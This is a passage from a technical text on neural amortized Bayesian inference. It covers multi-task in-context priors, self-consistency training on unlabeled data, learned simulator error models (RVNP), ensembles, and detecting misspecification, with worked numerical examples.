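A user can give the network evidence about which prior applies, instead of relying on one wide prior. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) put datasets from related tasks in the context before the dataset of interest. A hospital, for example, could supply the records of similar patients before those of a new one. The related tasks have different parameters drawn from the same distribution. Special markers separate the datasets, so the network can learn to use the earlier ones as evidence about the prior and not as further measurements of the new task.

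In training, each context had its own prior, a normal distribution over eight regression weights with a mean between −8 and 8. The context held 20 related datasets of 50 points each. The table gives the KL divergence from a reference that knows the prior mean, for logistic regression with 20 points from the new task. The last column is for a close approximation of exact updating that infers the prior mean from the same related datasets.

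| Prior mean | Network with related datasets | Network without them | Exact updating with related datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0051 | 0.0126 | 0.0022 |
| 8 | 0.0013 | 0.0370 | 0.0016 |
| 10 (outside training) | 0.0037 | 0.0627 | 0.0056 |

At a prior mean of 10, the network did slightly better than exact updating, which rules out any mean above 8. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the network extrapolates from one prior to another. In a harder test with a twisted, high-dimensional prior and a mean of 12, the network and exact updating were about equally far from the reference (0.262 and 0.246). The network took 6 milliseconds, while the sampler took more than four hours.

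Other changes to the prior caused more problems. A network trained on nearly normal priors still worked when the tails were moderately heavy, but failed when they were so heavy that the variance did not exist. Exact updating failed in almost the same pattern, so this error came from the class of priors, not the network. In another test, the error did come from the network, which had been trained on up to 10 related datasets. When it was given 15 or 20, its divergence from the reference was more than 20 times as large as with 10, while exact updating still did well.

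The most serious failure was on real temperature records from central Europe. When training covered the whole year, using two related datasets improved the average log loss on test data from −2.02 to −2.33 (log loss can be negative for continuous quantities). When Zhu and colleagues instead trained on January to mid-June and tested on July to December, using the related datasets worsened the log loss from −0.39 to 7.13 and raised the squared error from 0.007 to 1.254. A Gaussian forecast with that squared error and a suitable constant width would have had a log loss of about 1.5, so the network was almost certainly very overconfident too. Validation on the last two weeks of June had still favored using the related datasets.

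This method therefore suits cases where the prior differs between users but the relationship between parameters and data stays the same. It requires related datasets that share the new task's prior, and it makes the network rely on additional patterns that may not hold after a shift.

### Training on real data without answers

Scientists often have plenty of real datasets but don't know the true parameters behind them. Ordinary neural posterior estimation can't train on such data, because its loss needs the parameters. Mishra and colleagues avoid this requirement with a consequence of Bayes' rule. For any dataset $x$, the exact posterior satisfies

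$$\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\theta\mid x)}=p(x),$$

and the right-hand side doesn't depend on $\theta$. If we put the network's posterior in the denominator and the ratio changes with $\theta$, the network has made an error.

Mishra and colleagues compute a self-consistency loss on real datasets and add it to the ordinary loss on simulated ones. For each dataset, they take the ratio of the prior times the likelihood to the network's posterior density. The loss is the variance of the logarithm of this ratio over parameters drawn from the network's posterior. For example, if an unknown mean has a standard normal prior and the only observation is 2, with noise of variance 1, the exact posterior is normal with mean 1 and variance 1/2. If the network outputs a normal posterior with the right mean but a variance of 1/8, the ratio at $\theta=1.5$ is 2.1 times the ratio at $\theta=1$.

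In the earlier example with ten means, where an ordinary network's posterior collapsed to almost zero width, training with 32 additional unlabeled datasets prevented the collapse. The posterior stayed accurate even for data further from the center than any of these datasets, and training with as few as four helped noticeably. After training with unlabeled data from eight of the 15 countries, the network for the air-passenger model agreed closely with MCMC on all but one country. For the nerve-cell model, the extra loss reduced the error of simulated voltage curves in almost all of 1,000 unusual datasets.

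The loss works best when the likelihood is known. If a second network has to estimate the likelihood, the two networks can be consistent with each other and both be wrong. For instance, a posterior equal to the prior is perfectly consistent with a likelihood that does not depend on the parameters. The ordinary loss on simulated data discourages this solution. Combining the two losses still helped when the likelihood was estimated, but it left larger errors than with a known likelihood, especially in the width of the posterior.

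Mishra and colleagues prove that, with a known likelihood, only the exact posterior of the stated model minimizes the self-consistency loss, regardless of the data used. The method therefore removes drift but does not correct misspecification. In the example with an assumed variance of 1 and a true variance of 4, a network with zero self-consistency loss would still be as overconfident as the exact posterior.

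### Learning the simulator's error

To correct a wrong model, the training has to change the model. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* does this with a method called robust variational neural posterior estimation, or RVNP. It treats each real observation as the simulator's output plus an error and learns the error's distribution from many unlabeled observations:

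1. Train one network to approximate the simulator's likelihood and another to approximate its posterior.
2. Choose a family of error models, such as normal noise with an unknown covariance. The covariance can be the same everywhere or depend on the parameters.
3. Adjust the error model and the posterior network together to make the real observations as probable as possible.
4. Fix the error model, add its noise to new simulations, and train the posterior network on them.

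With enough datasets from the wrong-variance example, this procedure could learn that the noise has an extra variance of 3 and widen the posterior accordingly. On benchmarks with deliberate simulation gaps, RVNP gave better-calibrated posteriors and outperformed earlier methods on several measures. The comparison included self-consistency training, which would be at a disadvantage here because it targets the misspecified model's own posterior.

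The improvement depends on choosing the right kind of error, because unlabeled data show how observations vary but not the cause. Suppose the model assumes that a parameter has variance 1 and that each dataset is a single measurement with noise of variance 1, so measurements should have variance 2. The real measurements have variance 5. RVNP with normal noise would treat the extra 3 as measurement noise and estimate the parameter as one fifth of each measurement. If the extra variance instead came from the parameter, the best estimate would be four fifths of each measurement. RVNP's squared error would then average 2.6, compared with 1.25 without any correction, and its 95% intervals would cover the parameter only about 72% of the time.

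RVNP assumes that the parameters keep their physical meaning and that the chosen family of errors can explain the gap. Fitting the observations well does not guarantee coverage. The method is most useful when a scientist has independent reasons to attribute the gap to the measurements, as with known reporting delays in an epidemic.

### Averaging several networks

Averaging the forecasts of independently trained networks removes the error that comes from their disagreement. Hülskamp and colleagues tested this on 30 real classification tables, with contexts of 1,000 and 10,000 rows. Averages of eight PFNs, or four for the largest size, consistently predicted better than their members did on average. Averaging over a learned distribution of a single network's weights added little, as did averaging over further weight settings sampled by starting from the trained ensemble.

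Averaging the forecasts of full-size networks would probably help only a little. If the labels followed the averaged forecast, the log loss would fall by about as much as the networks disagree, which was 0.0011 nats on tables within the prior's limits and 0.0043 nats on tables outside them.

Ensembles help with drift that differs between training runs, but not with a wrong model class. If eight networks trained on coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3 all copied exact Bayesian updating, a long sequence of flips from a fair coin would usually make all eight nearly certain of the same false bias.

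### Checking whether the context is surprising

A user who can't prevent an error may still be able to detect it. The usual check is to simulate many contexts from the training prior, compute a statistic for each, and see whether the real context's value is unusual among them. Schmitt and colleagues, for example, train a summary network so that its outputs follow a standard normal distribution on simulated data, then test whether its outputs on real data do the same.

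For the network trained on coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, flagging every sequence with 112 to 144 heads in 256 tosses would catch 96% of fair coins and wrongly flag only about one training sequence in 3,000.

But a true process outside the class can produce contexts that look ordinary. Consider a network trained on coins of every bias that is given 100 tosses from the alternating machine. Under the training prior, every sequence with 50 heads has the same probability, so this one is no more surprising than a typical run of a fair coin. The log loss therefore looks normal, even though the next toss is certain and the network gives heads a probability of one half. Counting how often the result changes from one toss to the next would reveal the problem, but the user would have to think of that statistic in advance.

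The same difficulty affects summary networks. If the only summary of 100 measurements is their mean, a wrong variance is almost undetectable. If the summary also includes their standard deviation, a true variance of 4 instead of 1 shifts that output by about 14 times its normal sampling variation. But the shifted output is also an unfamiliar input to the posterior network, which is how Schmitt and colleagues' larger summaries made drift worse. Using separate summaries for detection and inference would avoid this conflict.

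*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* points out that a single dataset often holds too little information for any check. In the example where measurements have a variance of 5 instead of 2, about 78% of single measurements fall inside the model's 95% range. With 100 measurements, the sample variance would typically be more than ten standard deviations too high.

Surprise is also an unreliable sign of drift. About 3% of the simulator's output is at least as extreme as the ten observations near 2 on which the network collapsed, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would not flag them. Checking whether several networks disagree can catch some of these cases without labels, but not errors that the networks share.

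An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. A variance of 5 would raise the same alarm whether the parameters or the measurements varied more than assumed, but RVNP's correction would help in one case and do harm in the other. A comparison with MCMC would reveal drift, but not which of the model's assumptions was wrong. Identifying the wrong assumption requires outside information, such as repeated measurements of the same object or a few cases with known parameters.
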